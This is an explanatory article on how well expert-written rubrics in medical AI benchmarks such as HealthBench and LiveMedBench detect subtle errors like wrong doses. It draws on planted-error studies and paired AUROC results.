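# How well expert-written rubrics catch subtle errors in medical and other high-stakes AI advice

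## How does an expert-written rubric turn an answer into a score?

Rubric-based evaluation grades the free-text answers of AI models against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. Each criterion is worth points. Positive criteria add points for something an answer should contain, and negative criteria subtract points for something it should not. A grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the total of the points for the criteria it meets. In medicine, physicians usually write the criteria. The grader is nearly always a second AI model, because one run of a large test requires tens of thousands of decisions. A person who does the same job is called a physician grader.

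HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is the best-known test of this kind, and companies now cite scores on it and its successor as evidence that their systems give good medical advice. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026).

### From exam questions to free text

Early evaluations of medical AI relied on multiple-choice exams, especially MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing tests. MedQA now leaves little room to measure improvement. In September 2026, OpenEvidence's model Darwin became the first to score 100% on it (Bruce, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, 2026).

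Even before models neared the maximum score on multiple-choice tests, the format had a weakness, because it checks only which option a model picks. Someone who asks a chatbot about a new prescription gets several paragraphs with an explanation, a dose, a timetable and some warnings, and any of these can be wrong even when the main recommendation is right. Open-ended questions also often lack a single verifiable answer, as Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rubrics Fail*, a study of the errors that medical rubrics miss.

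So free text needs another way of marking. Review by clinicians remains the gold standard, but it is too expensive to repeat for thousands of answers every time a model changes. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer, which is a poor guide in medicine because "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" overlap almost completely. An open-ended judge is an AI model that rates an answer without a list of specific facts to check. It is cheap, but its rating depends on what the model happens to know and look for. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation between such ratings and physicians' scores.

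Rubrics are a compromise in which physicians write weighted criteria once and a model applies them as often as needed. Dixit and Hosseini (2026) caution in *Are We Grading Properly?* that having physicians write the criteria may make each one clinically correct without making the rubric a valid measuring instrument.

### HealthBench and its formula

HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations about health. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open-source version of the test, 262 physicians from 60 countries worked with OpenAI's researchers on the original, and its rubrics contain more than 48,000 different criteria. Farrow and colleagues put the mean at 11.45 criteria per conversation, which is higher than dividing 48,000 by 5,000 suggests because some criteria are used in many conversations. About a fifth of the conversations concern health care in settings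 with different resources and customs, another fifth concern uncertainty, such as ambiguous symptoms, and just under a tenth concern emergencies.

Each conversation ends with a user message. The model under test writes the next reply, and the grader marks only that reply. Earlier turns provide context. The test therefore does not measure how the model would have steered the conversation up to that point, including which questions it would have asked.

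The grading model receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and marks the criterion as met or not met, with no partial credit. Each criterion requires a separate call to the model, so grading a single reply can take ten to twenty calls.

Physicians wrote most of the criteria for one specific conversation each. A smaller, generic set recurs with the same wording across many conversations. HealthBench Consensus, a subset of 3,671 conversations, uses criteria for 34 behaviours on which physicians agreed strongly. Another subset, HealthBench Hard, contains 1,000 difficult conversations. According to Inspect Evals, 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 8% communication and 4% following instructions. Because completeness is the largest category, an answer that mentions more of the right things tends to score higher.

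Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. The score for one reply is

score = (points of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of all positive points)

An answer meets a negative criterion by committing the fault it describes. This adds the criterion's negative points to the numerator of the score but leaves the denominator unchanged. An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1, and an answer with enough faults scores below zero.

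Take an invented case. A woman with a newly diagnosed underactive thyroid asks how to take levothyroxine, the standard hormone replacement. Her question comes with five criteria:

- +10: explains that she should take the tablet every morning on an empty stomach
- +8: tells her to have a blood test after six to eight weeks
- +5: asks about heart disease, pregnancy and other medicines
- +2: uses plain language
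- −8: suggests stopping the tablets once she feels better

The positive points add up to 25. An answer that meets the first, second and fourth criteria earns 10 + 8 + 2 = 20 points, so its score is 20/25 = 0.80. If it also suggested stopping the tablets, its score would be 12/25 = 0.48.

Suppose the answer mentions a usual adult starting dose of 100 micrograms a day, and someone changes it to 10 milligrams, a hundred times as much. The advice is now dangerous, but the answer still explains the empty stomach, mentions the blood test, reads plainly and does not tell her to stop. No criterion names the dose, so the score is still 0.80. Farrow and colleagues open their paper with a similar example, in which a safe instruction and a hundredfold overdose receive indistinguishable scores from the same rubric and grader.

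If the physicians had added a criterion worth 6 points for a correct starting dose, the sound answer would score 26/31, or 0.84, and the altered one 20/31, or 0.65. A generic penalty for inaccurate medical information might also lower the altered answer's score, but only if the grading model can produce the correct dose and checks the answer against it. The model would then be grading the dose from its own knowledge instead of the rubric, as an open-ended judge does.

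### Two later benchmarks

OpenAI followed HealthBench in April 2026 with HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' tasks in consultation, writing and documentation, and medical research. LiveMedBench, developed outside OpenAI by Yan and colleagues, draws its cases from online medical communities. Both use the same basic fraction, but their differences affect which errors can change a score.

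| | HealthBench | HealthBench Professional | LiveMedBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 5,000 conversations | 525 conversations | 2,756 cases |
| Criteria | more than 48,000 | 1,135 | 16,702 |
| Criteria per item (mean) | 11.45 | 2.16 | 6.06 |
| Who writes the criteria | physicians | physicians | an AI model, from physicians' advice |
| Standard grader | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4.1 |
| Scores below zero | count in the average | count in the average | become zero, case by case |

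HealthBench Professional has only two criteria per task, which leaves few ways for an error to affect the score and makes the possible scores coarse. A rubric with two positive criteria and no penalties can produce at most four different scores. Physicians partly made up for this by putting several requirements into one criterion. Dixit and Hosseini note two recurring templates, "at least one of the following" and "all of the following". Under the first, an answer that satisfies one item on the list gets the criterion's full points, however it handles the others.

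LiveMedBench was designed mainly to keep test questions out of training data. Every week, its pipeline collects new cases from four sites, two in English and two in Chinese, where verified physicians answer questions. One AI model extracts the patient's story, the question and the physician's advice. Another checks the advice against retrieved guidelines and research, and the pipeline discards the case if they contradict any of it. A small model, Qwen3-4B, then turns the remaining advice into a rubric. It assigns the case a theme, drops advice that doesn't fit it, and rewrites the rest as weighted positive and negative criteria. Two physicians checked 292 of these criteria, and one approved 96% of them and the other 91%.

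That is a good approval rate, but it covers only the criteria that exist. The theme filter removes facts before anyone writes a criterion about them. Yan and colleagues give the example of an emergency case, where the generator drops long-term dietary advice to focus on whether the patient needs urgent care. This is sensible for measuring triage, but it leaves no criterion to catch a mistake in the dietary advice. The physician's original reply also limits what the criteria cover, because a doctor answering a stranger online writes down what seems useful and leaves much out.

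The treatment of negative scores affects how much a bad answer lowers the average. Suppose an answer to the thyroid question met only the plain-language criterion and told the patient to stop her tablets. It would score (2 − 8)/25 = −0.24. HealthBench includes that negative score in the average and clips only the final mean to the range from 0 to 1. LiveMedBench would record a zero, the same as for an answer that said nothing useful and nothing harmful.

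### The scores and what companies claim from them

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported the results released at the launch of HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 outside it, while answers written by physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 and xAI's Grok 4.2 36.1. OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it, but it also published the data.

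Scores have risen since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 64.7 for GPT-6 Astra, a September 2026 model, and 60.5 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, had reported 63.4 for Astra, but OpenAI corrected the score after finding a misconfiguration in the test. For that announcement, OpenAI also tested competitors' models with the same procedure. Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 52.1.

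These later figures include an adjustment for length. OpenAI acknowledges that a longer answer has more chances to satisfy positive criteria, so a model can raise its score by writing more without becoming more useful. On HealthBench Professional, the company therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.2 before the adjustment, with a mean length of 3,185 characters. The extra 1,185 characters lower its score by about 3.5 points, to 64.7. The deduction discourages padding but does not depend on whether the extra sentences are true.

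Scores on the original HealthBench have changed much less. In an earlier chart from OpenAI, GPT-4o scored 32.0 and o3, a 2025 model, scored 59.8. GPT-6 Astra scores 56.9 before the length adjustment and 58.3 after it. OpenAI believes the test is approaching a noise ceiling for the strongest models, meaning roughly that differences between their scores now reflect inconsistency in the criteria and grading more than the quality of the advice. GPT-6 Astra scores 36.6 on HealthBench Hard and 95.5 on Consensus. On LiveMedBench, GPT-5.2 had the best result of the 38 models that Yan and colleagues compared, at 39.2%.

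Scores from different reports are not always comparable. When the maintainers of Inspect Evals ran o3 on 250 HealthBench conversations with GPT-4o mini as the grader, it scored 0.505, compared with 0.60 in the original paper. The different sample and grader lowered the score by almost 0.1.

A score of 59.0 means that answers earned, on average, 59% of the available points after penalties. It does not mean that 59% of the answers were right or that 41% contained an error. These measures can differ widely. OpenAI reports that before launch, physicians tested the same product, ChatGPT for Clinicians, in 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. The selection of tasks also lowers the benchmark score. About a third of the examples came from physicians who were deliberately looking for weaknesses in the models, and the designers overrepresented the hardest conversations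 by a factor of 3.5.

On the original HealthBench, physicians writing without AI scored 0.13, while GPT-4o scored 0.32. The gap is probably because the formula measures how much of a long checklist a reply covers and doctors do not write with a checklist in mind, rather than because their advice was so much worse. Physicians who were given answers from April 2025 models scored 0.48, while the models alone scored 0.49.

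Companies still use the scores in marketing. A week after the April launch, the health AI company Corti announced in *Symphony outperforms OpenAI on HealthBench* that its system had beaten every major provider. A press release published by PMLiVE as *Medscape Reports Strong AI Benchmark Results, Details Proprietary ClinVal Framework* presents Medscape's results on HealthBench Professional and another test as a reflection of the company's focus on quality and safety. Separately, OpenAI reported in June 2026 that a panel of physicians had rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, the free ChatGPT model, above answers written by other physicians, across 3,500 reviewed responses. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* noted that this comparison was also in-house and that OpenAI had not published the results for outside review.

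An average score can also hide failures on rare topics. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), a paper in *BMJ Mental Health*, identified 332 mental health conversations in HealthBench. More than a quarter of them concern postpartum depression, while 4.5% concern suicidal crisis and 0.9% concern psychosis. Psychosis therefore appears in only three of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, so a model could handle it badly every time without any visible effect on its overall score.

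### Kinds of error, and a way to measure whether a score registers them

The thyroid answer with the hundredfold dose shows one of several kinds of failure, and rubrics catch some kinds better than others. Failures differ in whether the answer says something wrong or leaves something out, and in how easy the mistake is to notice and for whom.

| Kind of error | Definition | Example from the thyroid case |
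|---|---|---|
| Error of commission | Something wrong or harmful that the answer says | "Stop the tablets once you feel better" |
| Error of omission | Something the answer needed to say for safety and did not | No advice to seek help for chest pain or a racing heartbeat |
| Overt error | A mistake that changes the main recommendation and that a competent reader would notice at once | Advice to treat the condition with diet in place of the hormone |
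| Subtle error | A mistake inside an otherwise sound and fluent answer, such as a wrong dose, cut-off or missing warning | A starting dose of 10 milligrams, or a first blood test after six months |
| Context-dependent error | Advice that is acceptable in general but wrong for this patient, place or point in the conversation | The usual adult starting dose for a woman who has mentioned her angina |

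The categories overlap. The 10-milligram dose is both an error of commission and a subtle error. A subtle error is hard to notice among correct sentences, but it is not necessarily minor.

Farrow and colleagues use a finer list of 13 error types, drawn from published studies of medical AI and revised with a panel of clinicians. Dosage errors and threshold errors, such as a blood pressure target of 135/85 where 130/80 is right, are subtle in the sense used here. A wrong diagnosis is often overt. Missed contraindications, where a drug is unsafe for a particular patient, depend on context; their example is the acne drug isotretinoin in pregnancy. They list omission separately from failure to seek information, in which the model answers without asking for facts or tests it needs. Other types concern false certainty or invented evidence, which may not change the recommended treatment.

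Coverage is the share of possible errors that at least one criterion in a rubric would detect. The thyroid rubric detects three of the six mistakes in the right-hand column above, so its coverage of those six is one half. The advice to stop the tablets triggers the penalty, the dietary advice loses the 10 points for explaining how to take them, and the late blood test loses 8. The overdose, the missing warning and the dose that ignores the angina do not change the score. Nobody can calculate the rubric's coverage of all the mistakes that an answer about levothyroxine could contain, because nobody can list them all.

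Researchers get around this with planted errors, known mistakes that they deliberately put into an answer. The result is a pair of answers, a sound version and a flawed twin, that differ in one respect. The same grader scores both against the same rubric. Paired AUROC summarises the outcome over many pairs:

paired AUROC = (pairs where the sound version scores higher + half the ties) ÷ all pairs

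Suppose the sound version wins three of ten pairs, the flawed version wins one, and six are ties. Each tie counts as half a win, so the score is (3 + 3)/10 = 0.60. A score of 1.0 means the sound version always wins, and 0.5 is chance.

Ordinary AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sound answer scores higher than a randomly chosen flawed one, even if they answer different questions. Paired AUROC compares only answers to the same question, which removes the effect of differences between questions. Suppose the sound and flawed answers score 0.9 and 0.8 on an easy question, and 0.5 and 0.4 on a hard one. The sound answer scores higher in both pairs, so paired AUROC is 1.0. Ordinary AUC is 0.75 because it also includes comparisons across questions, and the sound answer to the hard question scores lower than the flawed answer to the easy one.

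Paired AUROC ignores how far the score falls. A drop from 0.80 to 0.79 counts as a win, just like a drop to 0.10, although no clinician would consider 0.01 an adequate penalty for an overdose. A paired AUROC of 0.5 can mean either that every pair tied, so the error did not affect the scores, or that the sound version won half the pairs and lost the other half. The second result suggests a noisy grader more than a gap in the rubric. Farrow and colleagues therefore also report wins, ties and losses, and ties were the most common result.

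## When an error is planted in a good answer, does the rubric score fall?

The rubric score usually does not fall. Farrow and colleagues at the University of Oxford planted single errors in answers to questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, producing 6,344 pairs of sound and flawed answers. Both answers in most pairs got the same score, which is worrying only if the error was serious and the rest of the answer stayed the same.

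### Making the pairs

OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers to 500 HealthBench conversations, all 525 HealthBench Professional tasks and 585 English cases from LiveMedBench. Its average score on the HealthBench sample was 0.61, close to its published score. The researchers removed 11 refusals, along with 64 LiveMedBench answers whose scores were already too low for an error to reduce.

Two other models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, then separately assessed which of the 13 error types could be planted in each answer. For example, a dosage error requires an answer with a dose that matters. Under the instructions, advice to drink six to eight glasses of water a day does not qualify. An error type remained a candidate for an answer only if both models accepted it.

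A third model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, made the edit without seeing the rubric, so the rubric may have no criterion that concerns the error. The pairs therefore test both whether the rubric covers the error and whether the grader recognises it. An earlier test of automatically written rubrics used a model instructed to contradict the rubric, which guaranteed that some criterion concerned the error.

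In one example from the editing instructions, a patient's asthma has flared up after a chest infection. The original answer recommends 40 mg of the steroid prednisolone every morning for five days. The edit changes only the dose, to 5 mg. The patient would wait at home on a dose too weak to work, and the answer would read as carefully as before. A second example shortens a course of blood thinners from three months to three weeks. The edit changes both sentences that mention the length of the course, because a leftover "3 months" would reveal the error.

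Each edit had to pass two checks. First, a program compared the original and edited answers and rejected edits that changed too much. The limit was six tokens (words or pieces of words) removed and six added for a dosage error, and 90 of each for a treatment error. A fabricated citation could add up to two sentences. Second, GPT-5.6 Luna checked that the answer contained exactly one new error of the intended type, that the error could affect diagnosis or management, and that the text still read smoothly.

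The second check was fairly strict. Its instructions give an example of an edit that should be rejected, in which the blood pressure target for a patient with dangerously high potassium changes from 130/80 to 135/85. The reason given is that nobody would treat him differently. Farrow and colleagues use the same change to illustrate threshold errors in their list of error types, so an edit could fit the definition and still fail the check. The researchers retried each rejected edit once before discarding it. Of the 500 HealthBench questions, 458 produced at least one usable pair, and the average was about four.

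Finally, the benchmark's standard grader scored both versions against the benchmark's own rubric.

### Were the errors serious?

The researchers recruited 12 reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two senior physiotherapists and a clinical pharmacist) to assess 117 HealthBench pairs, nine for each error type. Two reviewers saw each pair, with the changed passage highlighted, and decided whether the change could alter the patient's diagnosis or management. Because the changes were highlighted, this exercise measured how serious the errors were, not whether clinicians would have noticed them.

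The reviewers answered yes in 80.3% of the 234 reviews. The two people who saw the same pair agreed 69.2% of the time, only slightly more than the 68% expected if each had said yes at random 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

Most of the disagreement came from four error types: fabricated evidence, overconfidence, unsupported additional diagnoses, and over-triage, which means sending someone to urgent care unnecessarily. Reviewers agreed on only 36% of these pairs. In one pair, the edit added an invented registry analysis of 15,000 cases to support a correct statistic about hair transplants. A physiotherapist thought this would not change the patient's care, since the answer already explained the risks and benefits. A doctor thought the patient might consent to treatment because of the invented evidence. Both positions are reasonable, and the two reviewers disagreed more about what counts as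 a change in management than about medicine.

For the other nine types, reviewers agreed on 84% of pairs and answered yes in 87% of reviews. One edit replaced "acetaminophen or ibuprofen" with "aspirin" in advice about a child's ear infection. Both reviewers objected, and one explained that aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness, in children. For dosage errors, threshold errors and under-triage (telling someone to wait when they need care), every reviewer answered yes for every pair. Nine pairs per type is a small sample, but scores probably didn't stay the same for these errors because the edits were trivial.

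### How often the score changed

| Benchmark | Pairs | Sound version scored higher | Tie | Flawed version scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Farrow and colleagues calculated these percentages by repeatedly drawing one pair at random for each question, so that questions with many planted errors do not dominate. For HealthBench, the wins plus half the ties give a paired AUROC of

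0.311 + 0.577 ÷ 2 = 0.311 + 0.2885 = 0.5995

which they report as 0.599, presumably because they rounded the percentages afterwards. Nearly half of that total comes from ties, and it is only about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect discrimination.

When the two HealthBench scores differed, the sound version scored higher in about 74% of cases. The flawed version scored higher in the other 26%, although planting a serious error should not improve an answer. Grader noise probably explains many of these cases. The grader marks the two versions in separate calls and may judge a criterion differently even when the edit has nothing to do with it. When the researchers had the same model grade the same pairs again on another day, the outcome changed for 13% of them, although paired AUROC barely moved. Noise can also put the sound version ahead. If it does so as often as it puts the flawed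 version ahead, only about 20% of the pairs (31.1% minus 11.2%) reflect real detection of the error. This estimate is rough because some edits may raise a score for other reasons, as when an unnecessary referral satisfies a criterion about seeking care.

HealthBench Professional performs barely better than chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.501 to 0.531. One likely reason is that each task has few criteria, and another is probably that some criteria combine several requirements. Dixit and Hosseini used an AI model to look for faults in the benchmark's criteria, and it flagged 29.6% as combining several requirements and 65.4% as misaligned or too rigid. If a combined criterion requires four items and the original answer contains only three, the answer has already lost the points, so an error planted in one of the three correct items cannot lower the score.

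Leading models now differ by a few points on HealthBench Professional, yet planting a serious error in an answer lowers its score in only 7% of pairs. This is awkward for companies that use the benchmark to compare models.

### Which errors lower the score?

The results differ widely between error types. The table below gives the HealthBench results for 12 of the 13 types, leaving out failure to seek information, which had only six pairs. The last column shows how often the rubric contained a question-specific criterion about the content that the edit changed. Three AI models compared the criteria with the edits, and their majority vote decided each case.

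| Planted error | Pairs | Sound version scored higher | Tie | Paired AUROC | Errors with a relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 55 | 72.8% | 23.6% | 0.846 | 76% |
| Treatment error | 233 | 60.5% | 34.0% | 0.774 | 55% |
| Missed contraindication | 44 | 56.7% | 38.7% | 0.761 | 53% |
| Over-triage | 103 | 46.6% | 41.8% | 0.675 | 53% |
| Omission | 226 | 33.6% | 55.8% | 0.615 | 65% |
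| Wrong diagnosis | 118 | 31.3% | 56.0% | 0.593 | 59% |
| Overgeneralisation | 211 | 20.3% | 69.7% | 0.552 | 36% |
| Dosage error | 146 | 19.9% | 68.5% | 0.541 | 28% |
| Overconfidence | 73 | 17.8% | 72.6% | 0.541 | 21% |
| Additional diagnosis | 42 | 19.0% | 66.8% | 0.524 | 20% |
| Threshold error | 228 | 15.8% | 71.9% | 0.518 | 12% |
| Fabricated evidence | 436 | 18.8% | 65.6% | 0.516 | 5% |

Under-triage, treatment errors and missed contraindications were the only error types for which the sound version outscored the flawed one in a majority of pairs. Results for dosage errors, threshold errors, overconfidence, additional diagnoses and fabricated evidence were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

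Dosage and threshold errors are the most troubling. The clinicians considered every example they saw consequential, yet in about 70% of pairs with such an error, the sound and flawed answers got the same rubric score. On HealthBench Professional, where clinicians are the intended readers, the sound answer scored higher in 3.6% of the 193 dosage pairs and the flawed answer scored higher in another 3.6%, for a paired AUROC of 0.500.

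Fabricated evidence makes up almost a quarter of the HealthBench pairs, and in half of their ratings of this error type, clinicians judged that it would not change a patient's care. But including the four types on which clinicians disagreed lowers the overall result only slightly. If every pair counts equally, dropping all four raises paired AUROC from 0.59 to about 0.62.

The error types rank in a similar order on HealthBench and LiveMedBench, with a Kendall's tau of 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Under-triage and treatment errors again score highest, at 0.680 and 0.665, while dosage errors (0.512), threshold errors (0.517) and fabricated evidence (0.501) stay close to chance. HealthBench Professional has so many ties that its ranking means little, but missed contraindications, treatment errors and omissions score above chance on all three benchmarks.

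### Overt and subtle errors

Part of the table fits the expectation that rubrics catch overt errors and miss subtle ones. Errors that change the main advice, such as telling someone with chest pain to wait or recommending the wrong treatment, are near the top, while wrong doses and cut-offs in otherwise good advice are near the bottom.

Rubric scores did not always detect obvious errors better than subtle ones. A wrong diagnosis is one of the most basic mistakes, but the score fell in less than a third of the pairs, and paired AUROC was only 0.593. Missed contraindications can be harder to notice. For example, recommending aspirin for an ear infection looks harmless unless the reader remembers that the patient is a child. Yet paired AUROC for this error type was 0.761.

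Whether the rubric's writer foresaw the error matters more. The six error types with a relevant criterion in more than half of cases are also the six with the highest paired AUROC. A physician who reads a question about chest pain can see that urgency is the main issue, and will write a criterion about emergency care that a later under-triage error violates. But the physician cannot list every number a future answer might mention, or write a criterion in advance against a particular study that a model will invent.

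Having a relevant criterion doesn't fully explain how well rubrics detect an error. Wrong diagnoses had one slightly more often than treatment errors did (59% against 55%), but the rubrics detected them much less well. Farrow and colleagues' results for individual criteria suggest why. Treatment errors affected scores on generic criteria, such as those about following accepted practice, almost as much as scores on the relevant question-specific ones (paired AUROC of 0.667 and 0.677, calculated for each criterion). Wrong diagnoses barely affected scores on the generic criteria (0.522) and had only a small effect on the relevant specific ones (0.559).

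So the grader often gave both versions the same mark on a criterion that did concern the diagnosis, possibly because many criteria require only that an answer mention a condition. An edited answer can name the wrong condition as the likely cause and still meet such a criterion by listing the right one as a possibility. The planted diagnoses may also have been less blatant than the name suggests, because the automatic check rejected errors that were obvious from the prose alone, and the clinicians judged only 78% of them to matter.

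Edit size may also explain some of the ranking, because larger edits have more chances to affect a criterion. A treatment error could replace up to 90 tokens across six sentences and an under-triage error up to 85 across seven, while a dosage error could replace only six tokens. But size cannot explain the whole order either, because wrong diagnoses could replace about 75 tokens and fabricated evidence could add two sentences.

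### How far the results depend on the setup

The main objection is that a model inserted the errors on request. Mistakes that models make on their own may be of different kinds, and a single answer may contain several. Farrow and colleagues accept this limitation because planting the errors lets them know exactly what changed. Their results show how a given error affects a score, but not how often models make such errors, so nobody can use them to work out how many mistakes lie behind a published HealthBench score.

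Average paired AUROC on HealthBench was similar whichever model inserted the errors, at 0.599 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.611 with Qwen3.6-Flash and 0.608 with DeepSeek-V3.2. Some error types varied more. Under-triage had the highest figure in the table, 0.846 with Gemini, but fell to 0.721 with Qwen and 0.686 with DeepSeek. The high figure therefore partly reflects how Gemini wrote the edits, and it rests on only 55 pairs. Missed contraindications, with 44 pairs, ranged from 0.702 to 0.791. The error types with the lowest AUROCs varied less. Threshold errors reached at most 0.549 and dosage errors at most 0.562, and wrong diagnoses stayed between 0.562 and 0.593.

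A second problem is that nobody verified the original answers, so the "sound" version lacks the planted error but may contain others. If o3 had already given a wrong dose, replacing it with another wrong dose should not change the score, and the tie would be correct. The originals also earned only about 61% of the available points, which can hide the effect of an edit because an answer can't lose points on a positive criterion it has already failed.

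Farrow and colleagues repeated the HealthBench experiment with two other models and found that planted errors were easier to detect in worse answers, the opposite of what we would expect. Kimi K3 is a strong open model from 2026, and OpenBioLLM-70B is an older medical model with a very low score. DeepSeek inserted the errors in all three sets of answers.

| Model that wrote the answers | Mean score before the edit | Median length in tokens | Tie | Paired AUROC |
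|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.607 | 492 | 59.9% | 0.608 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.534 | 266 | 46.6% | 0.621 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 0.185 | 204 | 39.3% | 0.664 |

Errors were easiest to detect in the shortest and weakest answers. The researchers estimate that length explains roughly 35% to 43% of the differences between models and do not know what explains the rest. A long answer may state its advice more than once or satisfy a criterion in several places, so that one wrong sentence does not lower its score. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but if the pattern holds, rubric scores are least sensitive to errors in the long, polished answers that score best and that people are most likely to trust.

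Different types of error also stood out in answers from the weak model, OpenBioLLM. The paired AUROC for dosage errors was 0.670 in its answers, compared with 0.555 in o3's, and for additional diagnoses it was 0.729, compared with 0.512. Threshold errors stayed at chance, with a paired AUROC of 0.500. The rankings of error types were fairly similar for o3 and Kimi K3.

To limit cost, the researchers used a tenth of HealthBench and ran the alternative models only on that benchmark. The model calls for everything described here, along with some further checks, cost $1,136. A company that publishes a rubric-based benchmark could afford to run the same test before releasing it.

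### Reversed sentences and irrelevant text

A second study, *RubricRobustness* (Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, 2026), damaged answers much more crudely, and its result seems more reassuring. The researchers altered a growing share of the sentences in answers to HealthBench and to WildBench, a benchmark of general questions. They reversed the meaning of some sentences, deleted others at random, or added irrelevant text.

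Scores fell sharply when sentences were rewritten to mean the opposite, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant additions had much less effect. They often had to affect more than 35% of the sentences before the score dropped by a quarter.

The result for reversed sentences is compatible with the ties that Farrow and colleagues found. Reversing sentences throughout an answer turns "take the tablet" into "do not take the tablet" and contradicts the recommendations that physicians wrote criteria about. With enough reversals, some will affect a criterion even if the rubric covers only part of the answer, but a single planted error may fall outside the part it covers. If the slope means the change in score as the share of reversed sentences goes from none to all, then reversing one sentence in twenty would lower a HealthBench score by about 0.02 on average.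 A benchmark's scores can therefore fall when answers are heavily damaged and still not change when one dose is wrong.

The irrelevant additions resemble the planted errors that only add text, such as fabricated studies and unsupported extra diagnoses. Both leave in place every sentence that met a positive criterion, so the score can fall only if a negative criterion describes the addition or the grader decides that the new text undermines another part of the answer. The lay summary of *RubricRobustness* treats the failure to penalise such filler as a blind spot in the grading. Filler mostly wastes the reader's time, but an invented trial or a false second diagnosis can change what a patient agrees to.

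## Does the fault lie in the rubric or in the grading model, and can it be repaired?

A planted error can leave the score unchanged because no criterion covers it or because the grader misapplies the criterion that does. Better criteria would fix the first problem, and a stronger grading model would fix the second. HealthBench has both problems, and they are connected because the vaguer a criterion is, the more its result depends on which model applies it.

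### How often no criterion covers the error

Farrow and colleagues compared 1,602 planted errors with the HealthBench rubrics. For 66% of the errors, the rubric had no question-specific criterion about the content that the edit changed. Many of these cases involved fabricated evidence, but excluding that type of error only lowers the share to about 57%.

The researchers then calculated paired AUROC for individual criteria, where a win means the sound version scored higher on that criterion. Question-specific criteria reached 0.609 if they concerned the error and 0.508, indistinguishable from chance, if they concerned something else. Generic criteria reached 0.541. The paper's main text summarises this as question-specific criteria beating generic ones by 0.61 to 0.54, but the 0.61 covers only the 8% of question-specific criteria that were relevant to the error.

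Even 0.609 is low, because it means the sound version beat the flawed one on a relevant criterion only about 22 percentage points more often than it lost. Some of the missed cases are the grader's mistakes, but not all. The original answer may already have failed the criterion. The criterion may also cover the right subject but not the detail that changed, because a criterion counted as relevant to a dosage error if it referred to the drug. For example, an answer that gives 5 mg of prednisolone instead of 40 mg still meets a criterion that only requires it to recommend prednisolone. The grader would be right to give both versions the same mark, so the 66% probably understates the gap in coverage.

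The value of a relevant criterion depends on the type of error:

| Planted error | Paired AUROC, relevant question-specific criteria | Paired AUROC, generic criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 0.732 | 0.589 |
| Missed contraindication | 0.723 | 0.634 |
| Treatment error | 0.677 | 0.667 |
| Threshold error | 0.638 | 0.501 |
| Dosage error | 0.616 | 0.511 |
| Over-triage | 0.604 | 0.651 |

Generic criteria detect unnecessary trips to hospital about as well as wrong treatments, but wrong numbers hardly affect their scores. The figures for relevant criteria on doses and thresholds are rough because they are based on only 50 and 34 criteria, respectively.

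### The same errors under three rubrics

Each HealthBench conversation has only one rubric, so these results can't show what a more detailed one would have caught. To vary the rubric while keeping the errors fixed, Farrow and colleagues used MedHallu, a published set of medical questions, each paired with a correct and a false answer. The questions and correct answers are based on research abstracts, and an AI model wrote the false answers. MedHallu's creators rated each pair easy, medium or hard by how many of three strong models failed to spot the false answer. Farrow and colleagues kept 490 of 1,000 pairs. They dropped the rest because the correct answer relied on phrases such as "our findings", which make no sense without the paper and rarely appeared in the false answers.

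Three graders scored every pair against three rubrics:

- a handwritten generic rubric with the same 12 criteria for every question, including one that the answer contain no factual errors
- OpenRubrics, in which a small model writes about eight criteria for each question, under instructions to state universal principles
- RubricHub, in which several models write about 29 criteria for each question, most of them naming specific facts

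| Rubric | Pairs | Qwen3-14B | Llama3-70B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | all | 0.583 | 0.649 | 0.794 |
| OpenRubrics | all | 0.626 | 0.658 | 0.669 |
| RubricHub | all | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.826 |
| Generic | hard only | 0.397 | 0.500 | 0.641 |
| OpenRubrics | hard only | 0.513 | 0.582 | 0.580 |
| RubricHub | hard only | 0.736 | 0.767 | 0.792 |

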